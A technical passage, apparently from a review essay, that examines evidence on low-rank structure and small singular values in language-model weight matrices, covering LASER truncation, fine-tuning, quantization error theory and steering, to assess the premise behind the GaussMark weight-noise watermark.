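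Some gains on two-label tasks may also come from a shift towards the more common label. On TruthfulQA, RoBERTa scores 56.2% before and after truncation, and Llama 2 also scores 56.2% after truncation. A model that always gave the same answer would get this score if 56.2% of the statements had that label. On an epistemic reasoning task, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa and GPT-J both score 37.1% before truncation and seem to avoid the more common label. Always choosing that label would score 62.9%, close to the 63.4% that Llama 2 reaches after truncation, up from 44.8%. This explanation doesn't apply to the CounterFact result, because the answers there are open-ended.

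### Few components for a task, many in the matrix

LASER shows that a particular task can need few of a matrix's components, though the matrix may have many others that matter for other purposes. The GPT-J result therefore doesn't establish that the last up-projection holds its knowledge in 40 directions. Sharma and colleagues measured the entropy-based effective rank of the matrices that benefited from truncation and found it far higher than the number of components they kept, even in late layers, where effective ranks were lower than in early layers. The rise in perplexity also suggests that some of the deleted components mattered outside the task.

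Deleting the whole layer sometimes worked better than keeping it intact, although not as well as the best low-rank version. In such cases, the layer's net effect on the task was harmful. The residual connection carries the rest of the model's computation past the layer, so weakening the layer in almost any way could help. For example, Sharma and colleagues also raised GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact without using singular components, by setting the smallest individual weights in late feedforward matrices to zero.

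The best truncation also varied from task to task. For GPT-J, it was in the last layer for CounterFact, in layer 14 (counting from zero) for gender, and in layer 7 for TruthfulQA, where it kept 80% of the rank. If a matrix consisted of a single learned subspace plus noise, the same truncation should help with most tasks.

This makes LASER weaker evidence for the GaussMark argument than it first appears. LASER shows that a model can still work after a very large change to one late matrix, but a model that can work without the matrix altogether would tolerate that change whether or not the matrix had low-dimensional structure. Block and colleagues also tried truncating a matrix before adding their noise, and it did not help.

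### Generic words in late feedforward layers

To understand why deleting components can improve an answer, Sharma and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after truncation. Before truncation, the model had mostly responded with common words such as "the" or "of". When they rebuilt the matrix from its weak components alone, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right kind, such as the wrong language when the question asked for a language. They suggest that the strong and weak components lead to conflicting answers, and that combining them produces a generic word.

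Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) made this explanation more specific in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*. They distinguish predictions that depend only on the last token, such as "the" after "in", from predictions that combine several tokens of the context. They argue that feedforward layers tend to learn the simple associations, while attention learns to use the context. Truncating a late feedforward layer would then weaken the model's preference for the generic word, allowing it to predict the specific answer.

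Their clearest example uses Pythia-1B, an open model with saved checkpoints from throughout its training. Given the text "Madrid is located in", the full model assigns a probability of 0.499 to "the" and 0.079 to "Spain". Cutting the last layer's up-projection to 1.25% of its rank lowered the probability of "the" to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" to 0.300. The checkpoints show that the model learned to predict "the" within about ten training steps and the specific answer much later.

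Chen, Bruna and Bietti trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial task to see how the division of labour arises. Each sequence contains a trigger token several times, followed with equal probability by a target token or a noise token. The target stays the same within a sequence but differs between sequences, while the noise token is the same in all sequences. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model must predict the next token. It can learn the noise token as a fixed association, but to predict the target it has to use the earlier part of the sequence.

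The trained model predicted the noise token about half the time, as it should. Deleting the second feedforward layer made it predict the target with a probability of about 0.98, because the second attention layer had learned to attend only to earlier targets and not to noise. Deleting the first feedforward layer instead made the model predict noise with high probability. This difference between the two layers resembles the contrast between early and late layers in LASER.

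A calculation for a simplified model helps explain this. A feedforward layer sees only the last position, which always holds the trigger, so every training sequence pushes its weights towards the same association. An attention layer that has not yet learned where to look averages over all positions, and any one token makes up only a small part of that average. Let $N$ be the number of ordinary tokens, $\alpha$ the probability of noise, and $\eta_f$ and $\eta_v$ the learning rates of the feedforward and attention weights. After one gradient step from zero, the noise token leads the other tokens by about

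$$\Delta_{\text{feedforward}} \approx \eta_f\,\alpha, \qquad \Delta_{\text{attention}} \approx \frac{\eta_v\,\alpha}{N}.$$

With equal learning rates and 65 ordinary tokens, as in the experiment, the feedforward layer learns the association 65 times as strongly. Once the layer has learned it, attention benefits more from finding the target.

This explains why weakening a late feedforward layer can help, but not why the generic association should be stored in the layer's weak components. In the artificial task, removing the whole layer worked best. Chen, Bruna and Bietti do find noise in a weak component when they study a single matrix that must link each input to its own output and, with probability $\alpha$, to a shared noise token. The component with the smallest nonzero singular value stores the noise, so dropping it removes the noise from the predictions. They prove this for two inputs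 and $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4, but they use the matrix to model attention in a network without feedforward layers. For feedforward matrices, the most direct evidence is still the experiment in which Sharma and colleagues used only the weak components.

The Madrid example also shows that scoring only the next token can miss a correct answer. The full Pythia model continues the text with "the north of Spain", which names the country, but "the" counts as a failure. If the prompt ends in "the country of", the model's next word is "Spain". Sharma and colleagues allowed GPT-J one token on CounterFact, where accuracy nearly doubled. Llama 2 could generate up to ten tokens and gained only two points, from 35.6% to 37.6%. Scoring cannot explain all of the gains, though, because GPT-J rose from 51.8% to 65.9% on questions drawn from Wikidata, where it could also generate ten tokens.

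### Learned structure among the smallest singular values

Before removing weak components, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, looked for signs that training had shaped them. They compared the spectra of weight matrices from BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with the Marchenko-Pastur law, using the variance of each matrix's entries.

In all three models, the query matrices had clear outliers above the law's upper edge, while the attention output matrices stayed much closer to the law. Pythia's up- and down-projections had outlying singular values both above the upper edge and below the lower edge, as did BERT's up-projection in block 10. In Llama's block 10, the gate- and up-projections had small outliers but the down-projection did not. Staats and colleagues suspect that gating makes some of its weights redundant.

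The small outliers are informative because these matrices are elongated, and the singular values of a random matrix of that shape stay well above zero. To push a singular value below that range, training has to suppress one direction relative to the others. In a square matrix, small singular values are little evidence of training, because a random square matrix also has singular values near zero.

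To check whether the outliers relate to real text, Staats and colleagues compared each matrix's input directions $v_k$ with the eigenvectors $f_j$ of its activation covariance matrix, which are the independent directions in which its inputs vary. Their measure is the best match,

$$O_k = \max_j\, (v_k \cdot f_j).$$

The overlap equals 1 if $v_k$ coincides with one of the eigenvectors. For a random direction in BERT's 768-dimensional space, it would be roughly 0.12. In BERT's block 10, the overlap exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the up-projection's spectrum and was much lower in the middle, where the singular values follow the random law. The patterns were similar in the feedforward matrices of Pythia's block 10 and in the gate- and up-projections of Llama's block 10.

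In Pythia's checkpoints, the strongest components aligned with the inputs within the first 1,000 training steps. In the up- and down-projections of block 10, the weakest components aligned only later in training. The pattern also depends on depth, since the weak components of the down-projection in block 15 showed no overlap even at the end of training.

The overlap shows that training shaped these components, but not how much they matter. It takes the best match among all eigenvectors, whether the inputs vary strongly or barely at all along the matching one. As with the 2×2 matrix, a component's effect on the output also depends on the inputs. Removing component $k$ changes the output by $s_k (v_k\cdot x)\,u_k$, and the average squared change is

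$$s_k^2\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v_k\cdot x)^2\bigr].$$

Suppose one component has strength 2 and its inputs have a mean square of 1. Removing it causes a mean squared change of 4 in the output. Removing a component with strength 1 whose inputs have a mean square of 9 causes a change of 9, so the weaker component matters more.

### Removing one tenth at a time

Staats and colleagues tested the components' importance directly in Pythia. They ranked the singular values of each matrix, divided them into ten equal groups and set one group to zero in all matrices of one type, such as the up-projections. They then measured perplexity on a collection of books.

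Removing the strongest tenth of the components did the most damage for every matrix type. For query, key and value matrices, the damage decreased steadily towards the weak end. In the up- and down-projections, removing the weakest tenth increased perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle of the spectrum. Removing the weakest tenth changes the weights least, so the size of the change cannot explain the greater damage. Either inputs are strong along those directions or later layers are especially sensitive to the outputs they produce.

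This is a serious problem for a simple reading of the GaussMark premise, because ranking the components of a feedforward matrix by singular value does not rank them by importance. Components in the middle of the spectrum come closest to being unused, but even there, a component that looks random may still be needed. In a separate experiment on small image classifiers, Staats and colleagues trained one network in full and another with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The fully trained network reached 53.5% accuracy and the partly frozen one 46%. They then deleted singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two layers. The fully trained network still reached 50%, while the partly frozen one fell to chance.

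The frozen layers held only random values, but training had made the later layers depend on those particular values. The same could happen in a language model if part of a feedforward matrix stays close to its random initialization while everything around it trains. A random-looking bulk would then be necessary even though it held no information of its own.

### Before and after fine-tuning

LASER improves models by deleting weak components, yet Hsu and colleagues found small singular values essential. Staats and colleagues propose that weak components matter mainly after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. They point out that Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned their models before compressing them, while LASER truncates models without any fine-tuning.

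They tested this with BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They removed a tenth of the components from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning. When they removed the weakest tenth before fine-tuning, final accuracy stayed within the variation between five training runs, but when they removed it afterwards, accuracy dropped sharply. Removing the strongest tenth was harmful in both cases. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the weak components, and warn that truncating an aligned model, one that developers have trained to behave as intended, could undo its alignment.

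The comparison is not a fair test of this idea, because a model that loses components before fine-tuning can compensate during training, while one that loses them afterwards has no chance to. The same outcome could arise if fine-tuning made no special use of weak components and merely repaired the damage from removing them. A better control would give both models the same amount of training after the removal, or measure both immediately after it.

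The Pythia experiment comes close to the second option, and its result does not fit the proposed explanation. Staats and colleagues had not fine-tuned Pythia for any task, but removing the weakest tenth of the components in its up- and down-projections still raised perplexity. This does not contradict LASER, which also raised perplexity. LASER changed one matrix, selected because the cut improved accuracy on a particular task, while the Pythia experiment changed every matrix of a given type and measured general prediction. Weak components can help a model predict text in general and still interfere with particular answers.

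BERT-base is also very small by current standards, with about 110 million parameters, and BoolQ is one narrow task. The warning about alignment is therefore an extrapolation, since the experiments include no aligned chat model. Some evidence on larger models comes from Chen, Bruna and Bietti, who truncated one late down-projection to 2% of its rank in Phi-3 and in two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the base model and the one fine-tuned to follow instructions. They tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

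| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | +10.1 | +2.2 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | +1.4 | +0.7 | −1.7 | −2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | +1.0 | +0.9 | −0.8 | −2.7 |

If instruction tuning had stored its results in the weak components of that matrix, truncation should have harmed the tuned version of Llama clearly more than the untuned one, but it affected both almost identically. This result covers only one matrix, and tuning may have used weak components elsewhere, so it is evidence against the proposal but does not refute it. A later section covers studies that test the proposal more directly by comparing weights before and after fine-tuning.

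### Truncation in newer models

The same figures also partially replicate LASER on models from 2024, with much weaker results than GPT-J's on CounterFact. Only Phi-3 with a single example gained substantially. Llama's gains of about one point could be chance, and with the usual eight examples all three models did worse. We would expect roughly this pattern under the generic-association explanation if extra examples already steer a model away from generic answers, but Chen, Bruna and Bietti did not test that.

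Some later work has turned LASER into a compression method. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a version that sets a separate rank for each layer, on the grounds that layers differ in how much truncation they tolerate. The gains from truncating one matrix do not carry over to truncating all of them. In *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025), using low-rank compression to remove 10% of the parameters at a uniform rate lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy on open factual questions (NQ-Open) from 26.0% to 3.4%, and Llama 3 8B's from 29.0% to 3.1%. If each compressed matrix is stored as two thin factors, this 10% reduction means dropping about a third of the components in each of Llama 2's feedforward matrices and more than half in its square attention matrices.

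Factual recall, which LASER improved in GPT-J, suffered most among the five tests. Optimising the ranks instead of making them uniform preserved much more of it, with 22.1% for Llama 2 and 19.6% for Llama 3 at the same compression. Llama 2 gained two points on OpenBookQA, a small set of science questions, but neither model gained on factual questions.

Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, removed components from both ends of the spectrum in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-3-Mini. Deleting weak components appeared to produce a small gain only when they also scaled up the remaining components to restore the matrix's original norm. Because rescaling strengthens all the remaining components, they do not credit the gain to the deletion. They did not find LASER's effect, but their conditions were different. They edited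 a block of nine to twelve layers at once and chose the layers from the weights alone, whereas LASER searches for the one matrix whose truncation helps most.

Their results for the strong components are much clearer. In Llama-3.1-8B, they deleted the top 1% of components from the gate-, up- and down-projections in nine layers. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 17.2 points, compared with 2.6 points for matched random changes. The strongest components of feedforward matrices therefore carry a disproportionate share of what the model needs for these problems, as the GaussMark argument requires. But perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by only 0.14, so a low perplexity after a change to the weights is not enough to show that the model's abilities are intact.

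## What orthogonality to the learned weights does and does not guarantee

The first step of the GaussMark argument is that the learned signal in a feedforward matrix has low rank, and the second is that random noise is almost orthogonal to that signal. The second step holds equally well whether the signal has low or full rank, but orthogonality alone does not make noise harmless.

The calculations below all use one matrix $W$ with $m = 14{,}336$ rows and $n = 4{,}096$ columns, or 58.7 million entries. The up-projections that Block and colleagues watermarked in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have this shape. We assume that the signal in $W$ has rank $k = 410$, a tenth of the full rank. The noise $E$ has independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Block and colleagues set $\sigma^2$ to $3\times10^{-4}$ for Llama ($\sigma \approx 0.0173$) and to $10^{-5}$ for Mistral ($\sigma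 \approx 0.0032$).

### Orthogonality comes from dimension

Take any fixed matrix $A$ of the same shape. Its inner product with the noise is

$$\langle E, A\rangle = \sum_{i,j} E_{ij}A_{ij},$$

which is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers. It therefore has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\|A\|_F$. The noise itself has an expected squared length of $\sigma^2 mn$, and with so many entries its actual length barely varies, so $\|E\|_F \approx \sigma\sqrt{mn} = 7{,}663\sigma$. Dividing the typical inner product by the two lengths gives the typical cosine:

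$$\frac{\sigma\|A\|_F}{\sigma\sqrt{mn}\;\|A\|_F} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}} \approx 0.00013.$$

The size of the cosine does not depend on the rank of $A$. It is equally small if $A$ is the rank-410 signal, a full-rank matrix or a matrix with a single nonzero entry, as long as $A$ does not depend on the noise. The second step is therefore true, but it does not depend on the first. The noise would still be almost orthogonal to $W$ if every component of $W$ held learned information.

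A small cosine does give some protection when $A$ is a gradient. Let $G$ be the gradient of the log-probability of some text with respect to $W$. To first order, the noise typically changes that log-probability by about $\sigma\|G\|_F$, while a change of the same length along $G$ would change it by $7{,}663\sigma\|G\|_F$. Random noise is thus thousands of times less effective than an aimed change at making a particular text more or less likely. GaussMark's detector relies on the small overlap that remains.

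This protection, too, comes from the number of weights. It limits only the first-order effect, which is as likely to raise a text's probability as to lower it. The harm that does not average out is second-order, and a perturbation's cosine with any single weight matrix is a poor predictor of it.

### How much noise falls inside the signal's subspace

A stricter reading of "orthogonal to the signal" is that the noise mostly avoids the whole subspace the signal occupies. Low rank does help under this reading, but how much depends on what counts as the subspace. The signal has 410 input directions $v_i$ and 410 output directions $u_i$. Isotropic noise has equal expected energy (squared length) in every direction of weight space, so the share of that energy inside a subspace is the subspace's dimension divided by $mn$.

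| Part of the noise | Dimension | Share, rank 410 | Share, full rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| From signal inputs to signal outputs | $k^2$ | 0.29% | 28.6% |
| From any input to signal outputs | $kn$ | 2.9% | 28.6% |
| From signal inputs to any output | $km$ | 10.0% | 100% |
| Involving signal inputs, signal outputs or both | $k(m+n-k)$ | 12.6% | 100% |

The last row is relevant to the word "manifold" in the original argument. The matrices of this shape with rank 410 form a curved manifold of dimension $k(m+n-k)$, so about 12.6% of the noise energy is tangent to it at $W$. The cosine between the noise and its projection onto the tangent space is $\sqrt{0.126} \approx 0.35$, which gives an angle of about 69 degrees that few people would call almost orthogonal. With the narrowest definition, in the first row, the angle is 87 degrees.

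A small share of the noise energy can also have a substantial effect. The signal's input directions receive 10% of the noise energy but make up only 10% of all input directions, so the noise is as strong for an input that lies entirely inside the signal's subspace as for any other input.

### The disturbance of the output

To see this directly, multiply the noise by an input vector $x$. Each entry of $Ex$ is a sum $\sum_j E_{ij}x_j$, which has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2\|x\|^2$. There are $m$ such entries, so

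$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Ex\|^2 = \sigma^2 m\,\|x\|^2.$$

Neither $W$ nor the direction of $x$ affects the result. For an input of length 1, the output moves by about $\sqrt{m}\,\sigma \approx 120\sigma$, almost always to within 2%. An attacker searching for the most and least affected inputs would not find a large difference either, because every input of length 1 moves the output by an amount within the range of the singular values of $E$. By the Marchenko-Pastur law, these lie between about $\sigma(\sqrt m-\sqrt n) = 56\sigma$ and $\sigma(\sqrt m+\sqrt n) = 184\sigma$.

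Subtracting from the noise $E$ its projection onto $W$ would make the two exactly orthogonal. This would remove, on average, only one part in 58.7 million of the noise's energy, so the outputs would move almost as much as before.

Other orthogonal changes can be much worse. One example is the matrix $s_1 u_2 v_1^\top$, which sends the strongest input direction to the second output direction. Its inner product with $W$ is zero because $u_1$ is orthogonal to $u_2$ and $v_1$ to $v_2$. But after adding it to $W$, an input along $v_1$ produces $s_1(u_1+u_2)$ instead of $s_1u_1$, so the error is as large as the original output.

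Whether a disturbance matters depends partly on the size of the output it is added to. As an illustration, suppose that the signal's strongest component has strength 20 and its weakest has strength 1. The noise moves the output by about 2.07 at Llama's setting and 0.38 at Mistral's, for every input of length 1:

| Input of length 1 | Output length without noise | Relative error, Llama's $\sigma$ | Relative error, Mistral's $\sigma$ |
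|---|---|---|---|
| Along the strongest component | 20 | 10% | 1.9% |
| 10% of its energy along the strongest component, the rest outside the signal | 6.3 | 33% | 6.0% |
| Along the weakest component of the signal | 1 | 207% | 38% |
| Entirely outside the signal | 0 | undefined | undefined |

In the last row, all of the output comes from noise. If $W$ consists of the signal alone, it maps 3,686 of its 4,096 input directions to zero, while $W+E$ gives a nonzero output for all of them. Low rank is then a disadvantage for any input with a large component outside the signal.

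For inputs that are equally likely to point in any direction, the average squared output is $\|W\|_F^2/n$ per unit of squared input length. The ratio of average squared error to average squared output is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma^2 m}{\|W\|_F^2/n} = \frac{\sigma^2mn}{\|W\|_F^2} = \frac{\|E\|_F^2}{\|W\|_F^2} = t^2,$$

where $t$ is the length of the noise relative to the length of the weights. The dimension matters only through $t$. In a 100 by 100 matrix, the typical cosine between noise and weights is 0.01, about 77 times larger than in the 14,336 by 4,096 matrix. But if $t$ is 0.1 in both cases, random inputs produce outputs with a relative error of about 10% in both. A smaller cosine does not mean a smaller error.

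### What happens to the strong components

Isotropic noise spreads its energy over thousands of components of similar strength, so its spectral norm is only about $184\sigma$, while its Frobenius norm is $7{,}663\sigma$. At Llama's setting, these norms are about 3.2 and 133. This spread helps because a change with the same Frobenius norm concentrated in one component would overwhelm a learned component of strength 20.

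By Weyl's inequality, no singular value can move by more than the spectral norm of the change, so the strongest component in the illustration would keep a strength between 16.8 and 23.2. Its directions are also fairly stable if no other component has a similar strength. The noise maps $v_1$ to a random vector of length $120\sigma$, nearly at right angles to $u_1$, which tilts the output direction by an angle whose tangent is about $120\sigma/s_1$. The same reasoning applied to the transposed matrix gives a tangent of about $64\sigma/s_1$ for the input direction. With $s_1=20$ and Llama's noise, the output direction tilts by 5.9 degrees and the input direction by 3.2 degrees.

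Components of similar strength are less stable individually. If the 410 strengths are evenly spaced between 20 and 1, neighbours differ by only 0.046, and the same noise mixes neighbouring input directions by about 15 degrees. Most of this mixing is among components of nearly equal strength, so the subspace spanned by the strong components moves much less than the individual vectors. Weak components can disappear from the spectrum altogether. A component stands out from the noise only if its strength exceeds $\sigma(mn)^{1/4}$. This threshold is about 1.5 at Llama's setting, so a component of strength 1 would no longer produce a separate singular value. At Mistral's setting the threshold is 0.28, so all 410 components would remain visible.

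The kind of structure that Thamm and colleagues found in the top components of image classifiers would survive noise much weaker than those components. But even when the top components are stable, every output can have a considerable error, as the 10% error along the strongest component shows.

### The expected rise in loss

The next question is how errors in one layer's output affect the model's predictions. Write the entries of $E$ as one long vector $e$, and let $L$ be the average prediction loss as a function of $W$, with gradient $g$ and Hessian $H$. For small noise,

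$$L(W+E) \approx L(W) + g^\top e + \tfrac12 e^\top H e.$$

Each entry of $e$ has mean zero, so the gradient term averages to zero over draws of the noise. Two different entries are independent, so the products $e_ie_j$ with $i\ne j$ also average to zero, while each $e_i^2$ averages to $\sigma^2$. Only the diagonal of the Hessian remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(W+E)] - L(W) \approx \tfrac12\sigma^2\sum_i H_{ii} = \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H.$$

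A similar formula holds for the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the output distributions before and after the noise. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero without noise and never negative, so it has no first-order term, and its second-order term contains the Fisher information $F$ in place of the Hessian:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KL}] \approx \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,F = \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\nabla_W \log p(y\mid x)\bigr\|^2.$$

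For a single token position, the gradient with respect to $W$ is $\delta x^\top$, where $x$ is the input and $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the matrix's output, so its squared length is $\|\delta\|^2\|x\|^2$. The expected divergence therefore grows with the length of the inputs and with the model's sensitivity to the matrix's outputs. Neither the singular values of $W$ nor the angle between the noise and the weights appears in the formula, although the singular values can influence $\delta$ indirectly through the rest of the network.

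The trace is the sum of all eigenvalues, so the expected loss is the same whether a given total curvature is concentrated in ten directions or spread over a million. However, the loss varies more between random draws when fewer directions are sensitive. If the curvature is equal in $q$ directions and zero in all others, the standard deviation of the second-order term is $\sqrt{2/q}$ times its mean, or 45% for ten directions and 0.14% for a million.

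Low-dimensional sensitivity matters much more when we compare random noise with an aimed change. A change of length $\sigma\sqrt{mn}$ that lies within the $q$ sensitive directions raises the loss $mn/q$ times as much as the noise does on average. In Block and colleagues' measurements on Llama, noise raised the average loss on web text from 2.171 to 2.233, which implies a trace of about 415 if the quadratic approximation holds. If this total were spread evenly over 1,000 directions, an assumption made only for illustration, an aimed change of length 0.55 would raise the loss as much as random noise of length 133.

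### Testing the quadratic approximation

Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, used an expansion of this kind to predict the damage from quantization. For a model with several compressed matrices, they derive

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{PPL}(\widehat W)] \approx \mathrm{PPL}(W) + \sum_l \alpha_l t_l^2,$$

where PPL is perplexity, $t_l^2$ is the relative squared error of matrix $l$, and $\alpha_l$ is a constant for that matrix. They call the result a linearity theorem because perplexity rises linearly with the *squared* relative error. For isotropic Gaussian noise, the trace formula gives the constant directly. Since $\sigma^2 = t^2\|W\|_F^2/(mn)$,

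$$\alpha = \frac{\|W\|_F^2\;\mathrm{tr}\,H}{2mn},$$

with $H$ now the Hessian of perplexity.

They estimated the constants by adding Gaussian noise at 15 levels to one matrix at a time and fitting the rise in perplexity to $t^2$. They then quantized the whole of Llama 3.1 8B at different precisions and compared the measured perplexity with the prediction. The two agreed closely above roughly three bits per weight and diverged below that, where rounding errors are larger. The agreement supports both the quadratic approximation for moderate errors and the assumption that damage from different matrices adds up. The quantization method first applies a random rotation that makes the weights approximately Gaussian, so the experiment is weaker evidence about changes in a deliberately chosen direction.

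For arbitrary changes, the theorem needs a strong additional assumption. Within each matrix, the Hessian must be close to a multiple of the identity after scaling by the weight norms. This means the loss must be about equally sensitive to all directions in the matrix's weight space, which is the opposite of being sensitive mostly to a few directions. Isotropic noise does not require this assumption, because only the trace matters. Malinovskii and colleagues also point out that if the errors have mean zero, the theorem does not need to assume that training ended at a minimum.

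The evidence for the stronger assumption is thin. It comes from small subsets of the weights in OPT-125M, a small language model, because even one 768 by 768 matrix has a Hessian with hundreds of billions of entries. The corresponding parts of the Hessian were nearly diagonal, but small parts can be misleading because many tiny interactions can add up to one very sensitive direction. For example, a Hessian of the full size, 589,824 by 589,824, with 1 in every diagonal entry and 0.01 everywhere else would look nearly diagonal in any small part. Its largest eigenvalue would still be about 5,900, while all the others would be 0.99.

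*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) notes two further limits. The theorem does not directly apply to output errors weighted by real inputs, which many quantization methods minimise. And when errors are large, a method that does better on a single layer can do worse on the whole model.

Malinovskii and colleagues also estimated the constants without real text, by measuring the KL divergence on 287,000 random tokens. When they used these constants to decide which layers should get more bits, with an average of 3.25 bits per weight, perplexity was 6.39, compared with 6.36 when they used real text. This result fits the formula for the expected divergence. The direction of an input does not affect the expected disturbance from isotropic noise, which may be one reason random tokens worked nearly as well.

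### Aligned inputs

A better argument for the third step would replace orthogonality with two claims about how the model uses the matrix. The first is that real inputs lie mostly along strong components, so the disturbance is small compared with the output. The second is that later layers respond to only a few output directions, so most of the disturbance has no effect on predictions. If both hold, noise could be nearly harmless even though it changes every output.

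Arora and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, introduced a measure of the alignment between inputs and strong components. The *layer cushion* is the largest number $\mu$ such that

$$\|Wx\| \ge \mu\,\|W\|_F\,\|x\|$$

for every input $x$ that the layer receives on the training data. *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018) explains that a high value means that most of the signal lies along the large singular values, which makes the layer more resistant to noise. Combining the definition with the output error derived above gives

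$$\frac{\|Ex\|}{\|Wx\|} \lesssim \frac{\sigma\sqrt m}{\mu\|W\|_F} = \frac{t}{\mu\sqrt n}.$$

An input of average alignment has $\|Wx\| = \|W\|_F\|x\|/\sqrt n$, so $\mu = 1/64$ here and the relative error is $t$. The largest possible $\mu$ is one over the square root of the stable rank, reached when every input lies along the strongest component. Low rank therefore reduces the relative error if the inputs are aligned with the signal. If all 410 components of the signal are equally strong and every input lies within their span, the relative error is $t\sqrt{410/4096} \approx 0.32t$, about a third of the error for a full-rank matrix of the same norm whose components are all equally strong. With a stable rank of 41 and inputs along the top component, the error would be a tenth of that for the full-rank matrix.

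Arora and colleagues measured the cushion in VGG-19, an image classifier. It rose sharply during training, especially from layer 8 onwards, where most of the parameters are. They also found that the effect of Gaussian noise injected into a layer's input shrank rapidly in higher layers, according to *Improving Generalization of Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Margin Distribution* (2018). These results may not carry over to transformers. VGG-19 has no residual connections, so every disturbance must pass through the next layer's weights. In a transformer, the residual connection carries the disturbance forward at full size unless later blocks cancel it.

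The evidence from language models is mixed. When Staats and colleagues removed components, the strongest ones mattered most, which fits the first claim, but the up- and down-projections also depended on their weakest ones. This kind of alignment gives much less protection to inputs that depend on weak components.

### Outputs that later layers ignore

Even these inputs may be safe if later layers respond to few output directions. For an input of length 1, the vector $Ex$ has a length of about $120\sigma$, but this is spread evenly over 14,336 output directions, so the disturbance along any single direction chosen in advance is typically only $\sigma$. At Llama's noise level, the total error for the weakest component of the signal, with strength 1, is 207% of the output. But if the rest of the model responds only to that component's own output direction $u_i$, the error that affects it is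 1.7%. With $q$ relevant directions, the disturbance is about $\sqrt q\,\sigma$, so 410 directions would give an error of 35% for this component.

In a gated feedforward layer, part of this reduction follows from the architecture. Noise in the up-projection changes the layer's output by

$$W_{\text{down}}\,\bigl(a\odot Ex\bigr), \qquad a = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x).$$

The down-projection takes 14,336 numbers back to 4,096. For any given token, at least 10,240 directions of the widened vector therefore have no effect on the layer's output, and they contain at least 71% of the noise energy in $Ex$ on average. The gate determines which directions these are, so they differ between tokens. The expected squared change in the layer's output is exactly

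$$\sigma^2\|x\|^2\sum_i a_i^2\,\|c_i\|^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the $i$-th column of the down-projection. A layer with few open gates thus passes on less noise, though its normal output may be smaller too.

The disturbance then enters the residual stream, the vector that passes from block to block. Its effect on the output depends on the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of the logits (the final scores for all possible next tokens) with respect to that vector. If $J$ had a large null space, most of a random disturbance would lie in it and have little effect on the logits. For example, if 59 of 4,096 orthogonal directions affected the logits equally and the rest had no effect, a random vector would have only $\sqrt{59/4096} \approx 12\%$ of the effect of an equally long vector in the span of those 59.

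Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this null space is indeed large. They study steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to shift a trait such as politeness. Any part of the vector in the null space of $J$ would leave the output unchanged to first order, so many different vectors could have the same effect. They report effective ranks of 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. Here, effective rank is the number of singular values above 0.01. (They give null-space shares of about 94% and 86%, but these ranks imply more than 98% and about 93%.)

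However, these are ranks of the activation covariance matrix, not of the Jacobian. They describe the directions in which activations vary, but the argument depends on the directions to which later layers respond. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether these directions are the same. They also used only 200 prompts, so they could not have found more than 200 directions.

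Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments with the logits are a more direct test, and they give less support to a large null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered each model with a vector $v$, then added a random vector of the same length orthogonal to $v$. Across five traits, the random vector moved the logits 54% to 84% as far as $v$ had in Llama, and 85% to 105% as far in Qwen. If $v$ lay within a few dozen equally important directions and all other directions were null, the figure for Llama should have been near 12%. For Qwen, with 127 directions at the middle layer, it should have been 25%.

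Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which adding the orthogonal vector moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing $v$ with a random vector did. But replacement removes $v$ as well as adding a vector, so it moves the activations $\sqrt2$ times as far as addition alone. A model with no null space that responded equally to all directions would therefore give a ratio of about 0.71. In Qwen, all five ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. In Llama they were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, largely because $v$ had a stronger effect than a random vector.

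Their other tests show that quite different vectors can have similar effects on the traits they measured. Adding random orthogonal vectors of length 1 changed classifier scores for the generated text by an average of 0.119 standard deviations in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. But a politeness score can stay the same while the model's predictions change in other ways, so these results are weak evidence that adding such vectors is harmless in general.

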